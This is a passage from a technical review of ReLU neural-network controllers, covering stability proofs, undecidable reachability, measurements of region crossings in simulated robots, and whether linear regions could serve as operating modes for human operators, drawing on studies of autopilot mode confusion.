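In the vehicle example, one neural network steers and a second network with 50 units approximates the closed loop. The proof applies to this approximation and excludes a small box around the resting point. For the pendulum, the algorithm proved only that the state stays near the resting point, which is weaker than proving that it settles there.

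The computation needed depends mainly on the number of cells, because each cell needs its own multipliers, two for every unit. The spring and mass, with 64 units and 926 cells, gives a problem with about 121,000 unknowns. Each new unit adds multipliers in every cell and may also cut cells that were fine before. Samanipour and Poonawala say they can handle hundreds of regions but not thousands. For the runway model, Vincent and Schwager estimate that a comparable search would need about 400,000 unknowns even before adding any kinks, which is why they grew their regions of attraction backwards instead.

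### Larger loops

Two papers from November 2026 extend the range of these proofs. *Tropical Geometry-based ReLU Lyapunov Function and Controller Synthesis* deals with a weakness in Samanipour and Poonawala's method, which is that a unit added to repair one cell also changes V in others. It builds V as the difference of two maxima,

V(x) = max(0, α1·x, α2·x, …) − max(β1·x, β2·x, …)

where each β is a mix of the α's with weights that add up to less than one. (The argument for this needs non-negative weights.) In one dimension, α = 1 and β = 0.5 give max(0, x) − 0.5x, which is |x|/2. A function of this form is automatically zero at the origin and positive elsewhere, so the computer only has to make it fall along trajectories. If it can't, it adds another α or β. The name comes from tropical geometry, a branch of mathematics in which taking a maximum plays the part of addition, so that these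 maxima count as polynomials.

The largest example, a ten-variable model of an epidemic in which each variable is the infection level at one node of a network, took 67 minutes. An eight-variable epidemic with a neural controller took under five minutes, and designing a controller for a pendulum together with its V took 13 seconds. Run times grow with the number of linear regions in the loop. The proofs hold for ReLU models trained to imitate the true equations, and for the ten-variable epidemic the relative error was about 10 percent. Such errors matter most near the resting point at the origin. The first epidemic models were often not stable there even though the real system was, and no V can exist for an unstable loop. The correct behaviour near the origin had to be built into the network.

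*Hyperlyve* (Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues, 2026) uses the true nonlinear equations of motion, f, instead of an imitation, so only V is a ReLU network. Inside each region of V the slope p is constant, so V changes at the rate p·f(x), and the program only has to bound this rate over one small polyhedron. Checking that V is positive is easier, because V is affine on each region and takes its lowest value there at a corner. When a check fails, the program returns the states where it failed, and V is trained on them before the next attempt. The proof leaves out a box of one millionth around the resting point, where rounding errors would spoil the calculation.

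Their program also lists regions in parallel, since the regions that later layers create inside one first-layer region don't depend on those inside another. On a 64-core processor, it listed 6.37 million regions of a network with eight inputs and 512 units in under 16 minutes, while Vincent and Schwager's program didn't finish within an hour. For a collision-avoidance network with about 40,000 regions, their program took 8 seconds and Vincent and Schwager's took 350, though the older program was slightly faster on networks with a few hundred regions. The older program also gave wrong results when many boundaries met at the origin, as they do in a piecewise affine Lyapunov function.

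For a pendulum with a small neural controller, Yarbrough and colleagues found a V with 37 regions in 11 seconds, while three earlier tools took between five and twelve minutes. For a two-jointed robot arm with four state variables and a controller with four layers of 64 units, they found a V with 3,010 regions in 53 minutes. The earlier tools failed or ran out of time on the arm. An epidemic model with ten variables took only 77 seconds.

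The epidemics are an easy test, however. Infection levels can't be negative, so the healthy state is a corner of the domain. If recovery outpaces infection, some weighted sum of the infection levels falls from every state, and a V with a single affine piece would be enough. The robot arm is a better guide to what these methods can do with a demanding loop, but it has only four state variables, compared with twelve for an aircraft.

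Both controllers in Yarbrough and colleagues' examples use tanh units, so they have no linear regions. The regions in these proofs belong to V. They show where the value of V falls at a given rate, which doesn't tell an operator what the controller is doing. Controller regions are still essential to the fixed-point equations and to growing regions of attraction backwards, but the fastest recent stability proofs work region by region through a second network trained for the purpose.

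### Questions that no program can always answer

Even checking a given V is hard in the worst case. Yarbrough and colleagues prove that the problem is co-NP-complete, so a single bad state is enough to refute a candidate, but no known method always confirms a good one quickly.

Questions about unbounded time are harder still. In *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems*, Schilling and Zimmermann (2024) prove that no program can correctly decide, for every ReLU controller, whether a loop that starts in one given polyhedron ever reaches another. This holds even for a plant whose next state is simply the controller's command. Three state variables, six hidden layers, integer weights and a single starting state are enough.

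The proof builds a control loop that simulates a two-counter machine, a simple computer that runs a numbered list of instructions. Each instruction adds one to a counter, subtracts one from a counter, or jumps to another line if a counter is zero. No general method can determine whether such a machine will ever reach its last line, STOP. The loop's three state variables are the current line number n and the two counters, and one pass through the network carries out one instruction.

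For each line m, the network first checks whether that line is the current one:

y = max(0, n − m + 1), a = max(0, y − 2·max(0, y − 1))

For whole numbers, a is 1 if n = m, meaning line m is active, and 0 otherwise. To add one to a counter, the network adds a to both the counter and the line number, so nothing changes unless the line is active. For a jump, it uses max(0, a − counter), which is 1 only if the line is active and the counter is zero. The loop reaches the target "n is the last line" exactly when the machine stops. No program can always tell whether a machine stops, so no program can always answer the reachability question.

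Trained controllers don't look like this, and the counters can grow without limit, which no physical quantity does. But bounding the values alone wouldn't remove the difficulty. Schilling and Zimmermann cite an earlier undecidability proof by Siegelmann and Sontag for recurrent networks whose units only output values between 0 and 1.

A complete list of regions doesn't help here. A program can write out the control law in each of the finitely many regions of the network above, but it can't work out in general the order in which the loop will visit them over unlimited time. For an affine plant, it can determine whether the loop reaches the target within a fixed number of steps, because each step turns a finite set of polyhedra into another finite set. Checking one step, then two, and so on will therefore eventually find the target if the loop can reach it, but may go on forever if it can't.

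Proofs about all future time therefore depend on finding a certificate, such as an invariant set or a Lyapunov function V, and the search for one may never end. Samanipour and Poonawala mention a frictionless oscillator, which never settles. For this system, their algorithm would add units to V after every attempt without ever stopping.

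## Which regions does a running controller pass through?

No program can always predict the order in which a control loop will visit its regions, but you can run the loop and record the order. This record is more useful than the full list of regions to a person who has to follow the controller, because they don't need names for regions the state never enters. The cart released twelve metres from the mark has dwell times (the times between entering a region and leaving it) of 3.1 seconds in "accelerate", 0.8 in "ease" and 1.8 in "brake", then returns to "ease" and stays there.

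### Counting crossings along a path

Cohan and colleagues, who trained a network on a task much like the cart's, also made such records for larger controllers. A simulated controller computes one command per control step, so the record is a list of states. They join each state x0 to the next state x1 with a straight segment and find every boundary that the segment crosses. The points on the segment are

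x(r) = (1 − r)x0 + r·x1, with r between 0 and 1

Along the segment, each first-layer unit's weighted input changes at a constant rate, so it passes through zero at most once, and simple algebra gives the value of r where this happens. These values cut the segment into pieces. Within a piece no first-layer unit switches, so the second-layer units' inputs also change at a constant rate, and the program can cut each piece again the same way. After the last layer, every piece has its own activation pattern, and the number of crossings is the number of pieces minus one.

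Suppose the cart's controller samples once per second. At one sample the cart is 7.5 metres from the mark at 3 metres per second, so s = 1.5 and the cart accelerates. A second later it is 4 metres away at 4 metres per second, and s = −4. Along the segment s = 1.5 − 5.5r, so the second unit switches off at r = 0.09 and the first at r = 0.45. The program records two crossings, from "accelerate" to "ease" and from "ease" to "brake". But the controller computed commands only at the two samples, so it never used the "ease" law.

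Cohan and colleagues use three measures. R_T is the total number of crossings in a run, and R_U is the number of distinct regions that the path enters. The third is the density

ρ = R_T / (N·L)

where N is the number of hidden units and L is the length of the path through the state space. For the cart under continuous control, R_T is 3 and R_U is also 3, because the cart enters "ease" twice. The path is about 14 units long, so the density is 3/(2 × 14), or about 0.11. That length adds metres to metres per second as if they were the same thing. Measuring the distance in centimetres would make the density more than 80 times smaller without changing the cart's behaviour at all.

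These counts are of activation regions, so they include crossings that leave the control law unchanged. Such crossings should be a small minority, since most activation regions have their own control law.

### Four simulated robots

The main experiments use four standard simulated robots: HalfCheetah (a flat, two-legged runner), Walker, Ant and Swimmer. The reward is mostly for moving forward. Cohan and colleagues trained controllers with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common trial-and-error method, for two million control steps each. They trained 18 network shapes, with 32 to 192 units in one to four layers, five times each from different random starting points.

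The researchers expected boundaries to gather where the robot spends its time, since smaller regions allow finer control. To test this, they recorded a path taken by the fully trained controller and counted how many boundaries it would have crossed at each earlier stage of training. The number of crossings rose gradually, by about 50 percent over training. Relative to the number of units, the density of crossings was the same to within about 30 percent for all the network shapes, and slightly higher in deeper networks. The number of crossings therefore grows roughly in proportion to the number of units, however they are arranged.

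An increase of 50 percent is small for a controller that started out unable to walk. Cohan and colleagues also counted crossings along ten runs in which the robot received random commands, and the density was in the same range as on the trained path. For a HalfCheetah network with two layers of 32 units, they counted regions on flat slices through the 17-dimensional input space. A slice through three states from a trained run had 1,365 regions before training and 1,467 after it. A slice through three states from a random run had 1,708 before training and 1,394 after it.

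Training changes the control laws inside the regions and moves the boundaries, but leaves about as many boundaries around a useful path as around a useless one. It therefore doesn't seem to build a special set of modes for the states that matter. Cohan and colleagues conclude that the controllers improve mainly by fine-tuning, and that the function they compute along their usual paths doesn't become much more complex.

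### How long does a controller stay in one region?

The mean dwell time is the length of a run divided by R_T. Cohan and colleagues plot the crossings for runs of fixed duration, and the standard length for these four tasks is 1,000 control steps. The table gives approximate figures from the scales of their plots for networks with 32 to 128 units. The larger networks have more crossings and shorter dwell times.

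| Robot | Crossings per run | Crossings per control step | Mean dwell time in control steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 10,000 to 50,000 | 10 to 50 | 0.1 to 0.02 |
| Ant | 5,000 to 25,000 | 5 to 25 | 0.2 to 0.04 |
| Walker | 2,000 to 8,000 | 2 to 8 | 0.5 to 0.13 |
| Swimmer | 1,000 to 6,000 | 1 to 6 | 1 to 0.17 |

The simulator normally ends a Walker or Ant run early if the robot falls, in which case the true dwell times would be even shorter. The *compute metrics* script in the published code can run a controller with its exact commands or with the random variation that training adds to them. This variation shakes the robot, so counts made with it would be somewhat higher than in normal use.

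A HalfCheetah control step lasts a twentieth of a second, so the largest network in the table crosses about a thousand region boundaries per second. That is roughly one crossing per step for every three units in the network.

Most of the regions on the path never affect the robot. The path may cross 50,000 boundaries in a run, but the controller computes only 1,000 commands, so it can use the laws of at most 1,000 regions. The number of crossings describes how finely the network divides the space between successive states, not how often the controller changes its law.

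Activation regions are convex, so if two successive states were in the same region, the segment between them would cross no boundaries. HalfCheetah averages 10 to 50 crossings per step, so almost every step probably ends in a different region from the one it started in, and the controller's law then changes about twenty times per second. A small Swimmer network averages only about one crossing per step, so it probably stays in some regions for several steps.

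These averages may hide a lot of variation. A robot could cross many boundaries in a burst when its foot hits the ground and then stay in one region while the foot is in the air. Cohan and colleagues computed only the mean density of each path and suggest studying how the density varies.

The density is a poor guide to how often an operator would see a change. Swimmer has about ten times HalfCheetah's density but far fewer crossings, because its path through the state space is only a few hundred units long, compared with about 25,000. By default, the counting program, *regions_counting_1d.py*, rescales the states before counting crossings but measures the path's length on the raw states. Quantities with large numerical changes, such as joint speeds, therefore dominate the length. The density is useful for comparing networks on the same path but of little use for comparing robots.

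### Visited regions and existing regions

HalfCheetah's controller takes 17 inputs. A single layer of 64 units with 17 inputs normally has about 2 × 10^15 regions, so even a run that passed through 50,000 different regions would cover only about one in 40 billion. Listing every region is infeasible, but a program can easily list the ones a run passes through.

Cohan and colleagues measure repeat visits as R_T − R_U. For HalfCheetah, repeat visits reach at most about 25,000 while crossings reach about 50,000, so the largest plotted network seems to pass through at least 20,000 different regions in 50 seconds of running. The repeats come partly from the gait, since the legs return to nearly the same position in every stride. But the return is never exact, and the boundaries are so close together that a slightly different stride passes through some new regions.

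In *Visualizing and Understanding Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Cohan (2021) counted the regions of controllers with two state variables that had to move an object from rest and stop it at a target 100 units away. One briefly trained network with two layers of four units had 14 regions in the plotted part of the state space, and the object's path passed through nine of them. An operator could learn nine regions, though a run from a different starting point might visit others.

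When Cohan arranged the same number of units in more layers, the networks had fewer regions and the path visited a larger share of them. She suggests that this share measures how "smart" a controller is. That seems doubtful, because stacking units in narrow layers reduces the total number of regions, as Serra and colleagues' bottleneck effect would predict, so the share can rise without any improvement in the controller. Among networks with about the same number of weights, depth had no clear effect on the number of regions visited.

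The pictures in this earlier report seemed to show regions becoming finer around the path and the target, which fits the idea that training puts boundaries where they are needed. The later experiments, which counted regions exactly on harder tasks, found only the moderate increase. The earlier counts came from testing sample points inside a fixed window, which can miss small regions.

### Other tasks and other ways of training

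A running robot never settles, so its state keeps crossing boundaries. Many controllers instead bring a plant to a set value and hold it there. If that resting point lies inside a region, as the cart's does, the last dwell time is infinite, and the number of crossings depends only on how the plant gets there.

Cohan and colleagues tested one task that doesn't repeat itself, landing a small spacecraft. The trained controller's path crossed only about 100 to 600 region boundaries. If a landing takes 300 control steps, the mean dwell time is between half a step and three steps, much longer than HalfCheetah's but still well under a second. The number of crossings on the final path again increased gradually during training.

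Controllers trained with soft actor-critic (SAC), a second trial-and-error method that rewards varied commands as well as success, had a very high density early in training. The density then fell quickly and rose again, ending in a range similar to PPO's. For HalfCheetah networks with 64 to 192 units, the final paths crossed roughly 20,000 to 80,000 boundaries.

Cohan and colleagues also trained networks by imitation. For each of the 18 shapes, they recorded 500 runs of a trained HalfCheetah controller and taught a new network of the same shape to copy its commands. The copies earned about the same reward, but their paths crossed at most about 8,000 boundaries, compared with up to 50,000 for the originals. The density also didn't increase during training.

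The paper reports that the copies' densities were also much lower, but its plots make this hard to accept. The density scale goes up to 0.07 for the copies' final paths and 0.016 for the originals'. The copies' paths are also about ten times shorter, which is strange for robots that run about equally well, so the two sets of lengths may be in different units. The number of crossings doesn't depend on length, so it is the safer comparison.

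Cohan and colleagues offer two explanations for the difference. The first is that a trial-and-error learner starts with short, clumsy runs that shape its early boundaries, while a copy sees the full range of useful states from the start. The second is that the networks began with different random weights. The SAC results count somewhat against the second, because those networks also started differently from PPO's and still ended up with similar densities. Whatever the cause, two controllers can do the same job with very different numbers of crossings. Even the copies, though, could cross about eight boundaries per control step.

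Few researchers seem to have followed up on these measurements. *Geometry of Neural Reinforcement Learning in Continuous State and Action Spaces* (2025) studies the closely related question of which states a learned controller can reach, but its networks use smooth units and so have no linear regions to count. In Wabartha's HyperCombinator, the designer limits the number of linear laws in advance, so there is less need to count them afterwards. The evidence on dwell times therefore comes mainly from one group's experiments on simulated robots, and none of it concerns an aircraft or a process plant with a human supervisor.

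### Sensor noise near a boundary

A controller acts on the measured state, which never exactly matches the true state. If the true state is close to a region boundary, small measurement errors can put successive readings on opposite sides of it, so the active region changes even though the plant has hardly moved.

Suppose the true state stays at a distance δ from a flat boundary, and each reading has an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation σ in the direction across it. If p is the probability that a reading falls on the wrong side, two successive readings fall on different sides with probability

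2p(1 − p)

On the boundary, p is one half, so the region changes at half of all steps. One standard deviation away, it changes at about 27 percent of steps, and three standard deviations away, at about 0.3 percent.

Noise can keep changing the active region for long only if the state stays near a boundary. When the cart leaves "accelerate", s is falling by about 5 per second, so an error of up to 0.05 in s can affect which region is active for only about a fiftieth of a second. The switching can continue much longer if the plant rests near a boundary. In García Soto and Prabhakar's loop, all five regions meet at the resting point. If the plant stayed exactly at rest and the noise were equally strong in every direction, the active region would change at about 78 percent of steps for as long as the loop ran.

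With many units, the boundaries are so close together that noise can push the network's input across one almost anywhere. If a HalfCheetah network crosses 20 boundaries per step, the boundaries along its path are on average a twentieth of a step's movement apart, so measurement errors of about that size would often change the region.

This switching doesn't make the command jump, because the laws on either side of a boundary agree there and differ only slightly nearby. If the cart's true s is 1 and the reading is wrong by up to 0.05, the acceleration varies between 0.95 and 1. If the "ease" law applied on both sides of the boundary, it would vary between 0.95 and 1.05. In García Soto and Prabhakar's controller, the steepest slope is just under 1, so a measurement error of 0.01 changes the command by less than 0.01, whichever regions the readings fall in.

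If a thermostat had a single threshold at 20 degrees, misreadings near that temperature would turn the heater fully on or off, wearing out the switch. Engineers prevent this by setting the switch-on threshold below the switch-off threshold. A ReLU controller can work without this gap, although a display of its active region would flicker.

The protection depends on moderate slopes. If the cart's rule used 1000 × s instead of s, errors of up to 0.05 in the readings of s would make a resting cart keep switching between full braking and full throttle.

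## Can a person use linear regions as operating modes?

A display could name a ReLU controller's active region exactly, but with most trained controllers the name would change before anyone could read it. Pilots have lost track of modes even when there were far fewer of them and they changed far less often. Researchers have analyzed some of those cases in detail, and we can infer from them what a mode must be like for a person to use it.

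### A climb that did not stop

*Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises* (Rushby, 2002) analyses an error from a NASA study in which twenty-two airline crews flew realistic missions in DC-9 and MD-88 simulators. One crew had levelled off at 2,100 feet when they received clearance to climb to 5,000. The captain entered 5,000 in the altitude window, which armed the autopilot's altitude capture, a setting that makes the aircraft level off at the chosen height. He selected a climb of about 2,000 feet per minute. As the aircraft passed 4,000 feet, he pressed a button that made the autopilot hold an airspeed instead of a climb rate. Three seconds later the aircraft was close enough to 5,000 feet to begin levelling off, so the autopilot switched by itself to a mode called ALT CAP, which flies the final curve into level flight, and disarmed the capture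 setting.

A tenth of a second after that, the captain turned the vertical speed wheel up to about 4,000 feet per minute. Earlier in the climb, this would only have changed how fast the aircraft reached 5,000 feet. Now it took the autopilot out of ALT CAP, and with the capture disarmed, the autopilot would no longer level off at 5,000 feet. "Five thousand. Oops, it didn't arm," the captain said as the aircraft climbed through its assigned height. He levelled it off himself at about 5,500 feet. The panel did show the change, as one window read ALT CAP and another had gone blank.

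Rushby explains such surprises through the operator's mental model, the picture a person uses to predict what a machine will do. Bishop, Harrington and colleagues (2023) also trace mode confusion to inaccurate mental models in *System Theoretic Process Analysis for Identification of Sources of Mode Confusion*. A pilot might reasonably believe that the capture, once armed, stays armed until the aircraft reaches the chosen height or the pilot turns it off. Rushby wrote this belief as a state machine, a list of discrete states and the events that lead from one to another, and wrote the autopilot's logic as a second state machine. He then ran a program that tries every possible sequence of events on both, and it found the captain's sequence in 0.24 seconds.

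Leveson and Palmer, who had also studied the case, proposed a repair that treats ALT CAP as a control law for the last part of the climb and keeps the capture armed until the aircraft reaches the target altitude. Rushby's program found two more surprises in the repaired design, and none after he had dealt with those. The final model had seven states.

ALT CAP was a formal mode with its own control law, like a linear region. The repair works by letting the pilot ignore the mode, because he needs to know whether the aircraft will stop at 5,000 feet, not whether the control law has changed.

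### What an operator needs from a mode

There must be few modes. Rushby suggests measuring the load on an operator by the simplest mental model that can still keep track of the system. If that model needs many states, the system may be too complex for people to operate reliably. None of these researchers gives a maximum, but aircraft already have some control modes that pilots are not shown. In *Identifying Mode Confusion Potential in Software Design*, Rodriguez, Zimmerman and colleagues modelled a fictional flight management system based on the pilot's guide for the MD-11. Several of its control modes never appear on any display, and the researchers consider it clear that pilots should not have to know all the modes.

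A mode must also last long enough for a person to notice it. The captain's wheel movement came a tenth of a second after the switch to ALT CAP, too soon for him to have read the panel and changed his mind. People always become aware of an event some time after it happens (Bredereke and Lankenau, 2004, *Safety-Relevant Mode Confusions*), so a mode that ends within this delay can't guide anyone's actions.

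The operator must be able to recognise the mode, either from a display or from what the machine does. In Rodriguez and colleagues' system, an aircraft that descends too fast for an approaching speed limit can enter a mode called Descent Path Overspeed, in which the autopilot levels the aircraft. It resumes the descent once the speed is three knots below the limit. A message about the speed limit appears, but the panel that announces modes doesn't show the mode change. The researchers suggest adding "Stop Descent" and "Begin Descent" alerts.

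To test how much a display can help, Rushby gave his simulated pilot a faulty memory that could flip at any moment, so she might wrongly believe the capture was armed. A single light made up for this as long as she looked at it before every action. Her mental model could be wrong between actions because it mattered only when she acted.

Finally, the same action must have different effects in different modes, or there is no reason to tell them apart. Thimbleby, whose work Bredereke and Lankenau survey, defines a mode as a function from commands to their meanings within the system. Bredereke and Lankenau define a mode by what the system may do in the future, and count two modes as different only if the system may behave differently in a way that matters for safety. They take a black-box view, considering only what happens outside the machine, because that is all its user can observe. They compared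 their definition with eight others and found general agreement on what a mode is, except that Degani and Heymann look inside the machine.

### How regions measure up

The cart's three regions are easily few enough for a person to use as modes. So are García Soto and Prabhakar's five, and perhaps the nine that Cohan's small network passed through on its way to the target. A network with two inputs and four layers of 16 units has about 2,100 regions, whereas Rushby's autopilot had seven states in all. An operator's mental model would also need the transitions between regions, and with nearly four neighbours per region there are about 4,200 shared borders.

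An operator could leave out regions that the plant never enters. Rushby reports that Javaux and Polson found that people's mental models tend to drop parts of a system they seldom use. But in HalfCheetah, the state seems to pass through at least 20,000 regions of the largest network in 50 seconds, so dropping the unused regions still leaves far too many for an operator to use as modes.

The same controllers also stay in each region too briefly. The law in HalfCheetah's network changes about twenty times a second, so each law lasts about half as long as ALT CAP had been active when the captain turned the wheel. Showing the most common region of the last second wouldn't help, because the robot may use twenty different regions once each. Rushby's remedy for a forgetful pilot also fails here, because it requires the light to show the same thing when she looks and when she acts. A controller that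 holds a plant at a resting point inside a region does better, because the plant stays in that last region indefinitely. The cart also gives its operator time, because it stays in each region for at least 0.8 seconds.

Recognising a region from behaviour is hard because only the slope of the command changes at a boundary. With n state variables, the law for each command has n + 1 unknown numbers, so finding them takes at least n + 1 readings from inside one region. The cart needs three, and at ten readings per second about eight fall inside the "ease" region. HalfCheetah's controller has 17 inputs, so it needs 18 readings, but only one falls inside a typical region.

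A computer can find the active region from the weights, but the operator still needs a label for it on the display. An activation pattern of 64 ones and zeros would mean nothing to them. Displaying the region's control law would take 108 numbers for HalfCheetah, which has six motors, and they would change twenty times a second.

Linear regions best meet the requirement that the same action has different effects in different modes. The matrix K lists how strongly each command responds to each input, which is close to what Thimbleby means by a mode. Suppose the cart's operator can move the mark. Moving it 0.1 metres farther away raises the acceleration by 0.1 in "ease" but has no effect in "accelerate" or "brake". An operator would want to know about this difference.

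Neighbouring regions of a trained network often differ less, since usually only one unit switches between them. In García Soto and Prabhakar's controller, raising x1 by 1 in the lower-right region raises the first command by 0.252 and the second by 0.952. In the upper-right region, the second command rises by the same amount, but the first stays at zero. An operator who mostly watches the second command would see no change.

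### One more unit

Linear regions would be an odd choice of mode even if someone solved the problems of number and speed, perhaps with a slower plant and a very clear display. This is because regions depend on how a network computes its command as well as on the command itself.

Give the cart's network a third unit with a tiny outgoing weight:

u = −1 + max(0, s + 1) − max(0, s − 1) + 0.001 × max(0, d − 6)

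For a cart within twelve metres of the mark, the new term adds at most 0.006 to the acceleration, too little for anyone on the cart to feel. Yet the new unit's boundary, d = 6, splits each of the three regions in two, so the network now has six. A cart released twelve metres from the mark used to spend 0.8 seconds in "ease" before braking. Now it spends about 0.4 seconds in each of two "ease" regions.

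Ten such units, with their boundaries in general position, would give the cart 78 regions. If each unit added at most 0.006, the acceleration would change by at most 0.06.

The effect grows with the number of inputs. By the formula for a single hidden layer, a 65th unit adds 65 regions to a network with two inputs and 679,121 to a network with five, however small the unit's outgoing weight. An engineer who retrained the five-input controller with one extra unit could produce a machine that behaves almost identically but has hundreds of thousands more formal modes.

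Unless the outgoing weight is exactly zero, the laws on the two sides of the new boundary differ, so the two sides count as separate linear regions even if the difference is too small to matter. Bredereke and Lankenau's definition of a mode can ignore such differences, because they first reduce the system to its safety-relevant events and only then ask whether the future may differ. A change of 0.006 in the acceleration creates a new mode only if it can lead to a different safety-relevant event.

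Trained networks also show that controllers can behave alike but have different regions. Cohan and colleagues trained copies of HalfCheetah controllers by imitation, and the copies ran about as well as the originals with far fewer region crossings. A controller with tanh units could imitate the same gait with no linear regions. A supervisor watching all three controllers run would see much the same gait and have no reason to learn different modes for each.

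### Differences that lie elsewhere

Regions also do not capture some of the differences that an operator cares about most. Two carts can both be in the "brake" region, braking as hard as they can, when only one will stop in time. A cart four metres from the mark and moving at 2.6 metres per second stops without passing it. A cart two metres away and moving at 3 metres per second needs 4.5 metres to stop, so it overruns the mark by 2.5 metres before coming back.

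The line between the two outcomes is easy to find. While a cart brakes at one metre per second squared, the quantity d − v²/2 stays constant, because the distance it still needs for stopping shrinks exactly as fast as the distance left. The cart leaves "brake" when d = 2v − 1. From there, the "ease" law brings it to the mark without an overrun if d is at least v. The borderline cart therefore leaves "brake" at d = 1 and v = 1, where d − v²/2 is one half. So a braking cart avoids an overrun if

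d ≥ v²/2 + 0.5

In words, it needs its stopping distance plus half a metre. An operator could learn this rule and act on it, for example by clearing people from behind the mark. But the rule describes a curve through the middle of "brake", and all region boundaries are straight, so no list of regions contains this curve.

Vincent and Schwager's taxiing aircraft is a larger example. Its model has 93,298 linear regions but only two stable resting points, and a supervisor would want to know which of the two the aircraft is heading for. The unstable resting point presumably lies on the boundary between the two regions of attraction. If it does, and it is also inside a linear region, the boundary runs through that linear region, and two states in it can lead to different resting points.

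Collision-avoidance networks raise the same problem with their outputs. A typical one computes a score for each of five advisories (clear of conflict, a weak or strong turn to the left, and a weak or strong turn to the right) and issues the one with the best score. One network that Yarbrough and colleagues analysed has about 40,000 regions. If it issues five advisories, an average advisory covers thousands of regions, and the pilot sees nothing when the network moves between regions that give the same one. Nor do changes of advisory have to happen at region boundaries. Within a region, two scores follow two affine formulas, p1·x + q1 and p2·x + q2, and the advisory switches where they are equal, on the plane

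(p1 − p2)·x = q2 − q1

This plane usually cuts through the inside of the region, because no hidden unit switches there. The operating modes here are the advisories, which people chose and named before anyone trained the network.

### Where regions do work as modes

Linear regions could still serve as operating modes for very small networks. The cart's three regions have names that an operator would understand, and a person could learn the five wedges of García Soto and Prabhakar's controller from a single drawing. An engineer who wants usable regions could train a tiny network, as long as it still controls the system well enough.

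Regions where the command is at its limit are useful in networks of any size. Suppose a controller issues one command and clips it at an upper limit. Wherever the unclipped command exceeds the limit, the law is "u equals the limit", whichever hidden units are on. Because all the activation regions there share this law, those that touch form a single linear region, so even a large network can have a wide region that an operator would call "full throttle". This region matters to the operator because the command can't go any higher, so asking for more will have no effect. A region where the command is zero is just as easy to describe. In the left wedge of García Soto and Prabhakar's controller, for example, the plant moves with no control input.

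The number of possible combinations grows with the number of commands. Each of HalfCheetah's six motors can be at its lower limit, at its upper limit or in between, which allows 3⁶ = 729 combinations. An operator can also read from an actuator gauge that a command is at its limit, without knowing about linear regions.

The main precedent for affine pieces in practice is gain scheduling, which Cohan and colleagues mention. An aircraft's ailerons, the surfaces that roll it, produce a force that grows roughly with the square of the airspeed, so the same deflection has about four times the effect at 400 knots as at 200. An engineer might have the controller deflect the ailerons by one degree for each degree of error in the bank angle at 200 knots, but by only a quarter of a degree at 400 knots. The controller looks up this factor, called the gain, in a table for the current speed. Each entry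 in the table gives a simple linear law, and controllers like this have worked well for decades.

But engineers schedule gains so that the aircraft responds in much the same way at every speed. The control law changes to roughly cancel changes in the aircraft, so pilots don't usually need to know which gain is in use. Gain scheduling is good evidence that a machine can switch safely between many affine laws, and it works because nobody has to track which law is in use.

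Bredereke and Lankenau describe a similar choice in a robotic wheelchair called Rolland. It switches to obstacle avoidance by itself when something is in the way, and the user may not notice. After the detour, the user would probably still be holding the joystick in the same position, which would send the chair in the wrong direction. So the software steers the chair back to its original heading, and the user doesn't need to know that the mode changed.

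A ReLU controller with thousands of regions may be equally harmless. Bredereke and Lankenau require only that the machine never does anything the operator's mental model rules out, and always does what the model requires. The mental model can be much vaguer than the machine. "The cart goes to the mark and stops there, and it may brake hard on the way" describes the twelve-metre run correctly, whether the network has three regions or 78. Most other researchers in their survey who use model-checking tools require the mental model to be equivalent to the model of the machine. Bredereke and Lankenau consider this stricter than necessary, and suspect that the others require it because few tools can check the weaker relation. They also warn that a mental model that leaves too many possibilities open burdens the operator, who has to keep all of them in mind.

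### Claims that region formulas help people understand

García Soto and Prabhakar expect that listing a network's affine pieces will give insight into what it computes and so make it more interpretable. Their experiments measured running times on random networks and checked one loop for stability, and they leave the benefits for interpretability to future work.

Barua, Ahmed and Begum (2026) make a more detailed case in *Mechanistic Interpretability of ReLU Neural Networks Through Piecewise-Affine Mapping*. Their method, Re3, computes the affine formula that a network applies to one input, just as one finds a controller's law, and uses it to calculate exactly how much each input feature contributed to the result. They tested it on classifiers for flowers, wheat seeds, phone sensor readings, diabetes survey answers and spam emails. The table shows how many regions contained training examples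 and what share of the test examples fell into the largest regions (three for the flowers and seeds, two for the others).

| Data | Inputs | One layer of 8 units: regions | Share in largest regions | Three layers, 28 units: regions | Share in largest regions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris flowers | 4 | 12 | 80% | 35 | 57% |
| Wheat seeds | 7 | 26 | 55% | 52 | 38% |
| Phone sensors | 6 | 66 | 23% | 1,226 | 7% |
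| Diabetes survey | 16 | 14 | 88% | 1,456 | 11% |
| Spam emails | 57 | 195 | 17% | 1,981 | 8% |

The diabetes row is the best evidence here for regions that a person could learn. A layer of eight units with 16 inputs can have up to 256 regions, but only 14 contained training examples, and two of these covered 88 percent of the test examples. With 28 units, the two largest regions covered 11 percent. In Barua and colleagues' networks that take the raw pixels of handwritten digits, almost every image was in its own region.

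The regions also don't match the correct classes exactly. In the three-layer flower network, one region held five test flowers, only three of which were the same species. In the two-layer network, versicolor flowers were spread over several regions.

Barua and colleagues compared their method, Re3, with LIME and SHAP, two popular programs that estimate which features matter by changing the inputs and watching the result. The rankings mostly agreed, with rank correlations between 0.48 and 1. Re3 also gave identical explanations in 50 repeated runs, whereas LIME's rankings of the spam features had an average correlation of only 0.09 between runs. This consistency is an advantage, though it follows from the method, since the same input always gives the same formula.

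A region's formula may stop applying after a small change in the input. For the three-layer flower network, the reported median distance to the nearest boundary is about 0.11 standard deviations. For 90 percent of the flowers to be guaranteed to keep their formula, the measurements can change by only 0.012 standard deviations. These distances are approximate because the calculation divides each unit's input by the size of that unit's weights. Beyond the first layer, this gives a distance in the previous layer's outputs, which may be larger or smaller than the distance in the original measurements.

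An exact formula for one moment is useful to an engineer. If a controller gives a strange command, Re3 could show which sensor readings caused it, even though the region lasted only a twentieth of a second. But an operator needs to anticipate what the machine will do next, and a formula that is about to be replaced is little help with that.

Neither García Soto and Prabhakar nor Barua and colleagues tested their ideas on people. Barua and colleagues' networks were also classifiers, which have no plant, dwell times or operator. The simulator study that Sarter and Woods reported would be a good template for such a test. Researchers could run the same kind of mission with a small ReLU controller, give half the operators a display of its regions, and count how often each group correctly predicts what the aircraft will do.

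## Can regions be merged into a few usable modes?

An operator doesn't need separate names for two regions if the controller behaves the same way in both, so merging such regions would shorten the list of modes. Engineers have merged regions in another kind of piecewise affine controller for more than twenty years, mainly to save memory.

### Regions with the same law

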